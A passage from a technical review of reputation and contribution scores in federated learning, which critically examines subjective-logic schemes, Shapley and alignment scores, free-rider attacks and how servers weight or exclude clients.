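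Packet loss also changes a client's score even when the quality of its updates stays the same. A client whose every update is bad scores 0 over a perfect connection but 0.2 over one that loses 40% of its packets. If a server's own connection to a client loses no packets, its uncertainty is zero, and the fusion formula returns the server's own opinion unchanged. The formula then ignores the other servers' opinions, even if the server's own opinion rests on one verdict and theirs rest on many.

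Kang and colleagues call their version multi-weight subjective logic because it also weights verdicts by how recent they are and whether they are good or bad, and opinions by frequency of contact. They took the weights from an earlier paper by Kang's group, *Towards Secure Blockchain-enabled Internet of Vehicles* (2018), which used reputation to choose the roadside units that maintain a vehicle network's ledger. In that paper, verdicts from the last three days have a weight of 0.6 and older ones 0.4, while bad verdicts have a weight of 0.6 and good ones 0.4. A record of 60 good and 20 bad verdicts of the same age has a weighted good share of 0.67, compared with 0.75 unweighted.

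The 2019 article states the opposite about effects, that positive interactions have the higher weight. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the simulation uses the vehicle paper's weights, and *Collusion-Resistant and Reliable Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (2025) cites the longer journal version of Kang's scheme as its reason for weighting negative events more.

Frequency is how often a server has dealt with this client compared with its other clients. Kang and colleagues write that frequent contact leads to a higher opinion of the client. In the vehicle paper's formulas, however, frequency affects only the weight an opinion gets when another server averages the opinions it has received. This averaging replaces discounting. A server that deals with one client unusually often gains influence over that client's score, whether or not anyone has reason to trust the server.

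### What the ten-worker simulation found

Kang and colleagues tested the scheme on handwritten digits with ten clients. Four had good data, four had images of only some of the ten digits, and two were malicious and changed labels in their training data. With the most uneven data reported, and with the attackers changing 90% of their labels, the model's accuracy was 76.12%, which was 7.7% lower than with one attacker.

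To test how reputation responds to a change in behaviour, they had one client behave well for six tasks and then work for 30 servers, training on bad data with probability 0.8 each time. Its score began to fall under all three reputation methods they compared. If the servers detect every bad task and verdicts do not age, good and bad evidence should balance after about ten further tasks when weighted equally, and after about six when good evidence has a weight of 0.4 and bad evidence 0.6. Consistent with this, the multi-weight score fell faster at first than the score from ordinary subjective logic.

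The third method, which was much simpler, subtracts the number of bad events from the number of good ones and divides by the total. After 12 iterations its score fell faster than the multi-weight score, and at low exclusion thresholds it gave a more accurate model. The two methods did equally well once the threshold exceeded 0.35, and above 0.45 ordinary subjective logic matched them too. Kang and colleagues object that the simple method would punish good clients for honest mistakes. This is plausible, but they did not measure how often any method excluded an honest client. The simulation supports excluding clients with poor records but gives little reason to prefer subjective logic for computing those records.

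### One verdict for every parameter

In *Securing Federated Sensitive Topic Classification against Poisoning Attacks*, Chu, Garcia-Recuero and colleagues (2022) again based uncertainty on evidence, but changed what counts as evidence. They built a browser extension that recognises web pages about sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics. Users can correct its labels, and their browsers use the corrections to train a shared model. The system has only one server, so there are no outside opinions for it to discount or fuse.

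In each round the server does the following:

1. For each parameter of the model, it sorts the values the clients sent. If the highest and lowest differ by more than 2, it moves both inward by one standard deviation, and repeats this until they no longer do.
2. It fits a straight line through the sorted values by repeated medians, a method that withstands errors in almost half the points. Each client's value gets a confidence score that is lower the further the value lies from the line.
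3. If the confidence is 0.1 or less, it rejects the value and puts the median of the clients' values in its place.
4. It counts each client's accepted values $r$ and rejected values $s$ over all parameters, and computes the client's score for the round.
5. It averages this score with the client's scores from earlier rounds.
6. It rescales the averages so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, and uses them as the clients' weights.

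With the default settings, the score for one round is

$$R = \frac{0.3\,r + 1}{0.3\,r + 0.7\,s + 2}$$

Because a rejection counts more than twice as much as an acceptance, a client needs 70% of its values accepted to score 0.5.

The average in step 5 covers the current round and the ten before it. Each round counts $e^{-0.5}$, or 0.61, times as much as the one after it, so the current round makes up 40% of the average and the latest three rounds make up 78%. After a single attack, five clean rounds undo 92% of the drop it caused.

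Step 6 gives the client with the lowest score a weight of zero in every round, even when every client is honest. Chu and colleagues do not discuss this effect. Three clients with scores of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 would receive 0, 33 and 67% of the total weight. A hospital or a user with unusual data could lose all influence because of a difference of 0.01.

Counting every parameter as a separate piece of evidence also removes the uncertainty that subjective logic is supposed to record. If a model has 1,000 parameters and the server accepts all of a client's values, uncertainty falls from 1 to 0.0066 in the first round. With a million parameters, it falls to 0.000007. But the values in one update come from a single training run on a single dataset, so they tend to be good or bad together and are nowhere near a million independent observations. As a result, a newcomer with one good round gets practically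 the same score and uncertainty as a client with a hundred good rounds.

The base rate then hardly matters either. With 1,000 accepted parameters, raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 changes a client's score by only 0.005. Chu and colleagues tested this range and took the stable results as a sign of a robust method.

Chu and colleagues also observed that clients with more parameters lost a larger part of their reputation after an attack. The score formula would produce this by itself, though they regard it as confirming their theory. The score for one round ranges from 0.11 to 0.80 with 10 parameters, and from 0.03 to 0.94 with 50.

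The server could avoid these problems by recording one of Jøsang and Ismail's partial verdicts per round, based on the share of values it accepted. Uncertainty would then be 0.67 after the first round and would fall only as the client took part in more rounds.

### The convergence theorem

Chu and colleagues prove that their method brings the model close to the best one. If $w_t$ is the model after $t$ rounds and $w^*$ is the best possible model, then with high probability

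$$\lVert w_t - w^* \rVert \le (1 - L\eta)^t\, \lVert w_0 - w^* \rVert + \frac{\sqrt{N}\,\Delta_1 + \Delta_2}{L}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $L$ measures how sharply the slope of the training loss can change, and $N$ is the number of parameters. The first term shrinks to nothing as training goes on. The second remains, and it contains the damage that attackers can do. The proof assumes that every client takes part in every round, that attackers are a minority, and that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it has a single valley with curved sides. The loss of a neural network, including the one in the browser extension, does not have this shape.

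The remaining error in the guarantee includes neither of the memory settings, the decay rate and the window length, because the proof uses only the lowest and highest scores possible in one round. A weighted average of past scores always lies between those limits, whatever the weights. The same guarantee would therefore hold for a server that kept no past scores. A guarantee that holds for every setting does not show that all settings perform equally well, and it gives no support for using scores from past rounds. Chu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the memory settings do not affect performance and leave them out of their sensitivity tests.

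The theorem also does not quite match the method, because the proof divides each client's score by the sum of all scores without first setting the lowest to zero, as the method does.

Chu and colleagues also infer that the error falls as the model grows, but this contradicts their own formula. For ten clients and the default settings, $\Delta_1$ is at least 177 with 1,000 parameters and rises towards a limit of at least 180. The bound multiplies $\Delta_1$ by $\sqrt{N}$, so this part of the error grows from over 5,000 to about 180,000 (divided by $L$) as the model grows from 1,000 to a million parameters. With more parameters, the lowest possible score gets closer to zero, and the proof must cover the case where one client holds nearly all the weight.

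### Tests against six other methods

The experiments are more favourable. Chu and colleagues used 442,190 web pages, half of them on sensitive subjects, and divided them unevenly among ten clients. They compared their method with plain averaging, the coordinate-wise median, FLTrust and three others:

- the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging;
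- FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another too closely;
- residual-based weighting, which uses the same regression as Chu's method but keeps no reputation.

Without attackers, the reputation method reached 82% accuracy after 24 rounds. The trimmed mean took 47 rounds, residual-based weighting took 52, and FoolsGold and FLTrust had not settled after 100. Final accuracy differed much less: 82.13% for the reputation method, 81.79% for residual-based weighting and 79.94% for the median.

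Three of the ten clients then attacked in every round. They labelled health pages as non-sensitive in one test and planted a backdoor in another, using ten common words from health pages as the trigger. The reputation method converged 1.6 to 2.4 times as fast as the others, and its accuracy was at least 1.4% higher under the label attack and 3.5% higher under the backdoor attack. When Chu and colleagues varied the attackers' share from 10 to 50%, the average attack success rates against the other methods were at least 72% higher, in relative terms, than against the reputation method. On small photographs, the reputation method was again the most accurate, but attacks succeeded less often against FoolsGold.

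Much of the gain in speed evidently has little to do with attackers, since the method's lead was at least as large without them. Chu and colleagues attribute the gain to the fact that the method gives more weight to clients that send consistent updates.

They also tested attackers that strike only once every 30 rounds. All seven methods kept the attack success rate low, and the reputation method had the highest accuracy. That result comes from the filter and the current round's score, not from memory of earlier attacks, because the server uses only the last ten rounds and has dropped each attack long before the next.

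The comparison with residual-based weighting comes closest to isolating the effect of the reputation score. Chu and colleagues ran ten rounds with two honest clients and eight malicious ones (a backdoor attack according to the text, changed labels according to the caption). From the second round on, the reputation method gave the malicious clients a weight of zero, while residual-based weighting gave them nearly the same non-zero weights throughout. Memory may not explain all of this difference, because the reputation method also turns confidence into accepted and rejected values, penalises rejections more, and sets the lowest score to zero.

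It is also puzzling that the method worked at all in this test, and Chu and colleagues do not explain why it did. Its regression and medians can tolerate wrong values only if fewer than half are wrong, and Chu and colleagues assume elsewhere that attackers are a minority. With eight attackers among ten clients, the median of each parameter would normally come from an attacker, so we would expect the filter to reject the honest clients.

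### Can attackers estimate their own score?

None of these attackers tried to protect its reputation. Chu and colleagues argue that even an attacker who knows the method can't mount a smarter attack, because the server computes the scores from all the clients' updates and attackers see only their own.

That argument is weak because their threat model gives attackers perfect knowledge of the training data and the learning algorithm, which is enough to reproduce what honest clients would send. Even without that knowledge, three attackers could train honestly on their own data, use the results as a sample of honest updates, and run the server's regression on them together with a planned malicious update. This would give only a rough estimate of the malicious update's score, especially with uneven data, but an attacker only needs to keep most of the update's values close enough to the line, much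 as Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attackers did to evade AFA's filter.

Chu and colleagues tested only data poisoning because users of a browser extension can change labels more easily than they can alter updates. That is reasonable for their application, but the tests don't show how well the method would work against attackers who write their updates directly.

### The trial with 50 users

Chu and colleagues also tested the system with 50 volunteers, who installed the extension and each labelled 20 web pages from a pool of 300 about COVID-19. For the test set, four privacy experts judged 100 other search results and agreed well enough on 85 of them. The model reached an average accuracy of 80.36%, levelling off after about 30 rounds. An older classifier, trained centrally on pages from before the pandemic, reached 53.13%.

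The improvement mainly reflects new training data. The trial had no run without reputation scores and included no deliberate attackers. Most users' scores ended in the middle of the range and a few near the bottom, which Chu and colleagues attribute to different ideas of what counts as sensitive. If they are right, the system was lowering people's reputations for honest disagreement.

### What later schemes kept

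Kang's version had more influence than Chu's. *Blockchain-empowered Federated Learning* (2024), a survey, presents Kang's formulas, including packet loss, as the standard way to compute a client's reputation. It also describes a variant by Gao and colleagues in which older evidence counts for less and a client's reward is its reputation multiplied by its contribution. *FREB*, a scheme for manufacturing companies, combines multi-weight subjective logic with Shapley values, a method of dividing credit among participants.

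*Collusion-Resistant and Reliable Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* keeps the packet-loss uncertainty and the heavier weight for bad events, and adds a reliability score for the servers. It addresses dishonest servers that secretly obtain clients' data and design easy tasks around it to inflate those clients' reputations. In a simulation with 50 clients and 10 servers, 5 clients colluded with 2 of the servers. Kang's model gave the colluding clients a score of 0.75. The new scheme gave less weight to servers whose scores differed greatly from the others', which lowered the colluders' score to 0.49. That was still slightly above the scores of honest clients with poor data, so the scheme excludes colluders by also setting a threshold for the reliability of the servers that vouch for them. These checks on the servers restore some of what Kang's version lost when it replaced discounting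 with an average.

In *TPFL* (2024), each client's model outputs its predictions as opinions, and the system screens updates by how uncertain those predictions are. Jøsang's opinions about a participant instead concern its record.

Several recent schemes do not use opinions. *MURIM* (2025) lists subjective logic as one method among moving averages, peer ratings and beta updates. Younesi and colleagues multiply a single reputation score by the client's number of training examples, and cap the size of each update. Bouchiha and Blanc also keep one number per client, and stabilise their moving average with a warm-up period. The warm-up allows for early scores resting on little evidence, but the server still cannot tell how much evidence supports any particular client's score.

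## Contribution-based scores and free-riders

Beta reputation and subjective logic both start from a filter's judgement of whether an update looks harmful. A contribution score instead estimates how much the update improved the shared model. A client can do well on one and badly on the other. A client that sends the model back unchanged does no harm but contributes nothing. A client that trains properly and also plants a backdoor may improve ordinary accuracy as much as any other client.

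Contribution matters most when clients expect something in return. *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok et al., 2025) gives the example of MELLODDY, a drug-discovery project in which competing pharmaceutical companies trained models together. Such partners are unlikely to keep cooperating if they distrust how the project divides the gains.

### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

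Both measures need a number $v(S)$ for the quality of the model that a group of clients $S$ would produce together, such as its gain in test accuracy. The leave-one-out value of client $k$ is what the full group $N$ would lose without it:

$$\text{LOO}_k = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{k\})$$

The Shapley value comes from game theory. Let the clients join one at a time, credit each with the improvement it brings on arrival, and average over every possible order. For $n$ clients this gives

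$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{k\}} \frac{v(S \cup \{k\}) - v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

Suppose participants A and B hold identical data and C holds different data. A alone, B alone, or A and B together raise accuracy by 42 points. C alone raises it by 30 points, and C together with A, B, or both raises it by 60.

| Order of joining | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 42 | 0 | 18 |
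| A, C, B | 42 | 0 | 18 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 42 | 18 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 42 | 18 |
| C, A, B | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| **Shapley value (average)** | 19 | 19 | 22 |
| **Leave-one-out value** | 0 | 0 | 18 |

Leave-one-out gives A and B scores of zero because either one can make up for the loss of the other. A server that dropped both because of these scores would cut the gain from 60 points to 30.

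The Shapley values add up to the full 60 points. They also give equal credit to clients that contribute equally, and none to a client that never improves any group. The Shapley value is the only scoring rule with these three properties and a fourth, additivity, though *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) considers additivity of little practical relevance to federated learning. These fairness properties do not stop an owner from enrolling twice with the same data. Without B, A would receive 36 points and C 24, so A's owner could raise its total from 36 to 38 by enrolling B as a duplicate.

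The exact calculation requires a separate training run for every group of clients, or about a thousand runs for ten clients and a million for twenty. A common shortcut trains only once and, in each round, tests every combination of that round's updates. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues compared the shortcut's rankings of nine clients with the exact ones, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On four image datasets, the correlation was between 0.97 and 1.00 for the shortcut and between 0.48 and 0.75 for leave-one-out. The number of combinations still doubles with every extra client. GTG-Shapley, a faster version that Pejo and colleagues tested, therefore samples the joining orders and skips rounds in which the model barely improves.

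Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, but each client knows its own. A client can therefore measure how much worse the new model performs without its update (its leave-one-out value) and how much the old model improves with only that update added. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues average the two values and rescale the results so that they add up to the total gain. In the example this gives 19.1, 19.1 and 21.8, almost exactly the Shapley values. In their experiments, the correlations with the round-by-round Shapley ranking were 0.89 to 0.94.

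The weakness of this score, called Fair-Private, is that clients report their own results. In *TRIP-Shapley* (2025), a method for networks without a server, clients inflated their reported scores up to 159-fold by adding a constant when data were uneven and nothing checked the reports. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues also propose a score called Everybody-Else, computed from the other clients' reports. A client can't raise its own score directly, but it can still lower its rivals'. The drawback is that a client with nothing to offer gets credit for being in the group. In their three-client example, a client that improves no group receives a quarter of the total.

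### Alignment with the aggregate

A much cheaper substitute needs no test data. The server checks whether a client's update points in the same direction as the combined update, on the assumption that the clients are mostly right. Xu and Lyu (2020), in *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need*, built a complete system on this idea. In each round the server does the following:

1. It scales all updates to the same length and adds them up, weighting each by the client's reputation from the previous round.
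2. It computes the cosine similarity $c_i$ between client $i$'s update and this aggregate.
3. It updates the client's reputation with a moving average, $r_{\text{new}} = 0.95\, r_{\text{old}} + 0.05\, c_i$.
4. It permanently removes any client whose reputation is below $1/(3N)$, which is a third of an equal share among $N$ clients.
5. It rewards the remaining clients with different amounts of the aggregate. A client with half the highest reputation receives half of the parameters, those with the largest values.

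The moving average smooths out noise from single rounds, and it works with other contribution scores too. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning Incentive Mechanism under Buyers' Auction Market*, measure contribution with the Banzhaf index, which is similar to the Shapley value but gives every group of clients equal weight. After each task, they set a client's reputation to a weighted sum of its old reputation and its latest contribution.

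In Xu and Lyu's version, past reputation counts for less than its 0.95 weight because the server rescales reputations to add up to one. Suppose ten honest clients have an alignment of 0.8, two free-riders send random numbers with an alignment near zero, and all start with equal reputations. The reputations add up to 0.95 + 0.05 × 8 = 1.35 before rescaling, so each free-rider keeps 0.95/1.35, or 70%, of its reputation per round. It falls below the threshold in the fourth round, compared with the 22nd without rescaling. Xu and Lyu report that free-riders were removed within five rounds. With 100 honest clients at the same settings, the old reputation would keep only 19% of its weight, so the method would be close to a per-round filter.

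Removing these free-riders did little to improve the model. Plain averaging worked just as well with them included, because random numbers average out to zero. The benefit of removing them was that they no longer received the model.

Xu and Lyu's mechanism was less successful against clients that labelled images of 1 as 7. Some kept enough reputation to stay, since most of their training was honest. With 11 such attackers and 10 honest clients, Xu and Lyu still report 93.5% accuracy and no 1s classified as 7s, but this is weak evidence that the mechanism works. In follow-up runs with five honest clients, the attackers' updates dominated the aggregate and the server expelled the honest clients, who then trained alone, unaffected by the attackers. The comparisons with other defences are also doubtful, because the coordinate-wise median reached an accuracy of only 0.3% with two label-changers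 among 12 clients, when guessing among ten digits would give 10%.

The methods differ greatly in what they need:

| Score | Test data | Extra model tests | Server must see single updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | yes | one per client | no, if clients report their own scores |
| Shapley, exact | yes | $2^n$, each after a full training run | yes |
| Shapley, round by round | yes | $2^n$ per round | yes |
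| Fair-Private | yes, at every client | two per client | no, but clients report their own scores |
| Everybody-Else | yes, at every client | two per client | no, but clients report on one another |
| Alignment | no | none | yes |

### What the scores miss

An alignment score partly measures a client against itself, because the aggregate includes the client's own update. If all updates had the same length and were orthogonal to each other, each client's alignment would be exactly proportional to its weight in the average. Under FedAvg, that weight is the client's share of the data. In Xu and Lyu's system, it is the client's existing reputation, so in this case the scores would reproduce the previous round's scores.

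Real updates are not completely unrelated, but Pejo and colleagues found nearly this pattern when they divided small photographs very unevenly among five honest clients. An alignment score averaged over all rounds gave 0.556 to the client with 51% of the data and 0.054 to the one with 6%. The clients' Shapley-type scores, computed with GTG-Shapley, ranged only from 0.187 to 0.219.

When the clients had similar data of differing quality, alignment did better. Pejo and colleagues gave the five clients increasing shares of random labels, from none to 100%. Alignment ranked all five correctly. The Shapley-type score was highest for the client with 75% random labels, although the differences were within the noise. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues report a worse result for alignment, whose rankings had a correlation of at most 0.21 with the Shapley rankings. But the formula they give compares whole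 models instead of updates. Models that start a round from the same parameters point in almost the same direction, so this comparison probably understates how well alignment can work.

Neither type of score can replace a filter. Suppose an attacker trains honestly on its own data but adds a few images with a backdoor trigger. The server's test set contains no triggers, so $v$ rises as it would for an honest client, and so does the attacker's score. Most of the update also points in the usual direction. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) describes work that rewards clients for making the model more resilient to attack, but the server would need to know a particular backdoor's trigger to test for it.

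Contribution scores can miss even cruder attacks. In a test with four honest clients and one that changed its labels, the attacker's Shapley-type score was 0.192, while the honest clients scored between 0.191 and 0.222. When the server also used Zeno, a filter that tests updates on trusted data, the attacker scored highest. Pejo and colleagues suggest that robust filters had already removed most of the damage the score would have measured.

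A client can also target the score itself. Pejo and colleagues let one client, which knew the server's test data and the other clients' updates, design its update to maximise its own score. With evenly distributed data, this roughly tripled its leave-one-out value in the third round and doubled its Shapley-type score. The update also tended to improve the model, so the victims were the clients who lost credit. The attack in *ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) needed much less information. Attackers with poor data predicted the next shared model from the last few and sent updates that led towards it. This earned them high scores under five contribution methods while the model's accuracy held up. Since the prediction takes almost no computation, a client with no data could try something similar.

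### How free-riders fake an update

A free-rider wants the finished model, or the reward, without doing the training. Unlike a poisoner, it has an incentive to leave the model intact.

The simplest free-rider returns the model it received unchanged. This works because averaging still succeeds when some clients contribute nothing. If such clients hold half the weight, the model moves half as far in each round but in the same direction. *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi, 2020) proved that, under simplifying assumptions about the loss, training still converges on average to the model that the honest clients would have produced. The final model varies more from run to run as the free-riders declare more data.

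A server can easily spot a model that comes back unchanged, so the free-rider may add random noise. The noise can pass for the normal variation in honest updates, which clients compute from random samples of their data. Fraboni and colleagues proved that training still converges on average with this added noise too. They tested both methods on images and Shakespeare's text, with five honest clients and 1, 5 or 45 free-riders. Training became extremely slow with 45 free-riders, but final accuracy was similar throughout, so a filter that looks for damage to the model would detect little.

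Free-riders who imitate real updates are harder to detect. Every client receives the shared model in each round, and the difference between the last two models is the average update from the previous round. *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019), the first study of the problem, showed that a free-rider can send this difference as its own update. Models change slowly after the first few rounds, so the old average usually still improves the model, and a check on test accuracy is unlikely to expose the free-rider. Several free-riders using this method would send identical updates, but they can add a little noise to make them differ.

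Alignment scores can even favour the imitator over honest clients. Suppose the updates of ten honest clients share a common part of length 1, and each update also has an individual part of length 2, unrelated to the others. An honest client's alignment with the average is then 0.53. Averaging removes most of the individual parts, so if the common part stays the same from one round to the next, a free-rider scores 0.71 by sending the previous round's average.

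Lin and colleagues' detector combines a neural network that flags unusual updates with a measure of how widely an update's values are spread. In tests, all on handwritten digits, it gave a single free-rider among 100 clients the highest suspicion score in every reported attack. When 20 free-riders submitted imitated updates with added noise, no threshold completely separated them from the honest clients. Imitators were easier to detect when clients joined only some rounds, because they submitted the difference between the last two models they had received, which then covered several rounds and was too large.

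### When a long record helps

Lin and colleagues assumed that the server keeps no history and that free-riders never do any honest work. A history of scores should help when each round gives a weak but consistent signal, but a free-rider can weaken that signal by working honestly at first. Suppose an honest client's score averages 0.30 and a free-rider's 0.25. If the free-rider works honestly for the first 50 of 100 rounds, its average rises to 0.275, which halves the gap. And if imitation scores higher than honest work, a longer record makes the server more likely to rank the free-rider above honest clients.

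*Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026) tests a detector called WEF-defense with and without memory. Each client reports how often each parameter in one layer of the model changed by more than the average amount during its training. The server looks for clients whose pattern of changes differs from the others', normally after adding up each client's patterns from all rounds. All ten clients worked honestly for two rounds, and then three began free-riding. The table gives some of the F1 scores, which are 1 if the server flags exactly the free-riders and 0 if it flags none of them. CIFAR-100 consists of small photographs in 100 classes.

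| Data | Fake update | All rounds added up | Current round only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, uneven | received model plus noise | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| MNIST, uneven | imitation | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, uneven | imitation plus noise | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100, even | random numbers | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100, even | imitation | 0.78 | 0.52 |

Dropping the memory improved detection in 24 of the 32 combinations of data and attack and made it worse in six, including all four attacks tested on evenly distributed CIFAR-100 images.

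Nakamura attributes the harm from adding up reports to the free-riders' honest first rounds, which stay in the total. That can't be the whole explanation, because on MNIST many free-riders were still undetected after 50 rounds, when the two honest rounds made up only 4% of the record. Adding up reports may also hide a sign of free-riding. A client that invents only its final parameters has to report that each parameter changed either in every training step or in none, whereas honest training gives intermediate counts. When many of these invented reports are added up, the total contains intermediate counts too.

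Nakamura's own method evaluates each round separately. The server knows which models it has sent out, so it can work out what an imitator would report and compare that with what each client reports. The method combines this test with the older comparison between clients. With one free-rider among ten clients, the F1 score was at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 settings. It stayed above 0.95 in two further tests in which a different client cheated in each round, which would leave little trace in any one client's record.

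This success shows that a server can gain more from knowing how free-riders cheat than from watching them for longer. Nakamura did not test the new method with memory, however, so the result does not show that single rounds are better.

### Honest clients that look like free-riders

The new method also flagged honest updates when no client was free-riding, 9.7% of them on CIFAR-10 and 8.8% on a dataset about people's incomes. Its worst result with a free-rider present came from a run in which an honest client's report happened to resemble the server's simulated one. Excluding the flagged updates barely affected accuracy, but the flags would matter if they made a client lose its payment or its place. Nakamura avoids this by sending every client the full model whatever the detector finds, so free-riders still get the model.

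Random errors like these should even out over many rounds, but errors that come from a client's data persist. In the three-client example, leave-one-out gives A and B zero in every round, the same score it would give a client whose empty updates the server ignores. The Shapley value gives them 19 points but gives such a client none. An honest client with 6% of the data will have a low alignment score in round 100 for the same reason as in round 1. Xu and Lyu leave open how to tell label-changers from honest clients that have less or worse data.

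Removing a client whose data are fully redundant affects the model no more than removing a free-rider. The difference between them is a matter of fairness, and the server can't tell them apart by the size of their contributions alone. Fraboni and colleagues recommend that projects routinely inspect how clients' data are distributed, which is possible among hospitals that know each other but hard among strangers.

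### Can rewards make honest work pay?

A server could try to make free-riding unprofitable instead of catching free-riders. In *A Reputation-Aware Defense Framework for Strategic Behaviors in Federated Learning*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that their reputation system makes honest work a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no client could gain by being the only one to change its behaviour. They evaluate each client on the alignment of its update (50%), how often it takes part (30%) and how consistent the length of its updates is (20%). The reputation $r$ is a moving average of these evaluations, with a weight of 0.9 on the past. A client's payment in each round is $\eta\, r\, \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is its alignment and $\eta$ sets the general level of pay.

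A client that cheats saves an amount $\epsilon$ in training costs but ends up with a reputation that is lower by $\Delta r$. According to Cai and colleagues, honesty pays if

$$\eta > \frac{\epsilon}{\Delta r\, \alpha}$$

The proof is only a sketch. Cheating brings a saving now but lowers later payments, and if $\eta$ is high enough, the later loss is larger than the saving. The reasoning is sound under that condition, but the condition assumes most of what the proof needs to show.

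Above all, it assumes that cheating lowers a client's reputation. If an imitator's alignment is 0.71 and an honest client's is 0.53, $\Delta r$ may be zero or negative. No level of pay then makes honesty worthwhile, and if $\Delta r$ is negative, higher pay makes cheating more attractive. If the server detects cheating only weakly, deterring it is expensive. For example, if cheating saves one unit, alignment is 0.5 and the reputation gap is 0.1, $\eta$ must exceed 20. An honest client with a reputation of 0.8 would then receive more than eight units per round for work that costs about one.

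The threat of losing future payments deters cheating only if the client also plans to stay. With a weight of 0.9 on the past, one bad evaluation takes effect gradually, so a client that leaves ten rounds later avoids about a third of the loss. In the last round, the client has no future payments to lose, and the only penalty is the effect of cheating on that round's alignment. The condition includes neither the number of rounds left nor how much the client values later income.

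Cai and colleagues tested the system on photographs, handwriting and hospital records, with up to 60% of clients behaving strategically. Some of these clients did only a fifth of the training, some skipped half the rounds, some cut their effort after the first 30% of the rounds, and some coordinated in groups to cut theirs. With 40% strategic clients, the system reached 77.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 73.8% for FedTrust, an earlier trust-based method, and 68.4% for plain averaging.

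However, these clients followed fixed scripts and did not use their payments to decide whether cheating was worthwhile. The experiments therefore test the system's robustness to lazy clients but provide no evidence about an equilibrium. Cai and colleagues also did not test the system without its memory of past rounds, so the effect of that memory is unknown.

Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. The evaluation formula cannot exceed 0.8, yet the reported reputations of honest clients are above 0.85. The server randomly chooses only 10% of clients in each round, so the participation term alone should limit a typical honest client to at most about 0.53, unless the server rescales the scores or counts only the rounds to which it invited the client. The same accuracy, 77.1%, is also reported for both 40% and 60% strategic clients.

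## Using the score: weighting, excluding and selecting clients

A server can act on a client's reputation score $R_k$ in three ways:

- Weighting multiplies the client's usual FedAvg weight by its score.
- Exclusion removes a client whose score falls below a threshold, either for some rounds or for good.
- Selection invites clients with low scores less often, for example with a probability proportional to $R_k$.

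Many systems combine them, as AFA does with weighting and exclusion.

### How far weighting reduces an attack

Suppose 20 clients have equally large datasets and six of them are malicious. Under plain averaging the attackers hold 30% of the weight. If honest clients score 0.9 and malicious ones 0.3, weighting lowers the attackers' share to

$$\frac{6 \times 0.3}{6 \times 0.3 + 14 \times 0.9} = \frac{1.8}{14.4} = 12.5\%$$

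That may still be enough to plant a backdoor. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) tested seven defences on small photographs against attackers who knew the defence and adapted to it. One or two malicious clients among 20 broke most of the defences. The six attackers' scores would have to fall to 0.11 to bring their combined share of the weight down to 5%.

We would expect scores of 0.9 and 0.3 if the filter accepts 90% of honest updates and 30% of malicious ones. That filter alone would reduce the attackers to about 12.5% of the accepted updates, which is about what weighting achieves without filtering. Doing both would leave the attackers with about 4.5%.

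Selection has a similar average effect but concentrates the risk in some rounds. If the server invites five of the 20 clients per round, in proportion to their scores, at least one attacker takes part in 54% of rounds. In those rounds, attackers have at least 20% of the weight.

### How exclusion makes an error permanent

The filter might reject 60% of the updates from an honest client with rare data. Under weighting, the client's score would settle near 0.4 and it would keep some influence, but AFA's 95% rule would almost surely block it for good if training went on long enough. If the filter's verdicts are independent from round to round, AFA would block about 11% of such clients within eight rounds and about half within 40. The server stops inviting a blocked client, so the client can never produce the evidence that would clear it. Muñoz-González and colleagues warn that weaker starting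 beliefs make it easier to block honest clients, but stronger ones would only delay the block in this case.

Real hospital data can produce errors this persistent. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) compared eight ways of combining updates on medical data from four to six real hospitals or regions. On skin images from six centres, Multi-Krum, set to expect one attacker, kept dropping the same centre although all six were honest. AFA's rule would block that centre after six rejections. Multi-Krum would then reject one of the remaining five in every round, so AFA could block a second honest centre too. Malkani did not test a reputation system, but one would have to base its scores on rejections like these.

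Malkani also measured how losing a hospital affects accuracy, by retraining without it. The largest centre held 53.4% of the skin images. When it attacked, the absence of its honest data lowered accuracy by 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points under four robust rules that ignore dataset size, while its malicious updates lowered it by only another 2.3 to 3.8 points. Excluding such a centre when it is honest can therefore do more harm than excluding it when it is malicious would prevent. Exclusion reduced accuracy even more on the excluded hospital's own patients, by up to 34 points for heart disease and up to 42 points for skin images.

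An operator cannot solve this by protecting small clients, because the client that loses influence differs from task to task. On the heart data, every robust rule that ignored dataset size reduced the influence of the smallest hospital, which had 30 training patients. On the skin images, the median cut the largest centre's influence to about half of an equal share. In both cases, the rules discounted the hospital with the most unusual updates.

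The clients that the filter rejects may also be those the model serves worst. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, studied training that deliberately enlarges the updates of clients whose data produce the largest model errors. A filter that rejects large updates rejected, on average, 22 to 36% of the updates from the worst-served fifth of honest clients, depending on the dataset, and up to 92% under the worst attack. Their filter reduced the average to between 0 and 10%, but it needs a small trusted dataset with 20 labelled examples of every class.

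Choosing a threshold is difficult too. *MURIM* scores clients on whether they report their computing resources honestly and add the agreed amount of privacy noise. In a test on uneven income data, 10 of 100 clients were dishonest.

| Exclusion threshold | Honest clients removed | Liars kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 0.15 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
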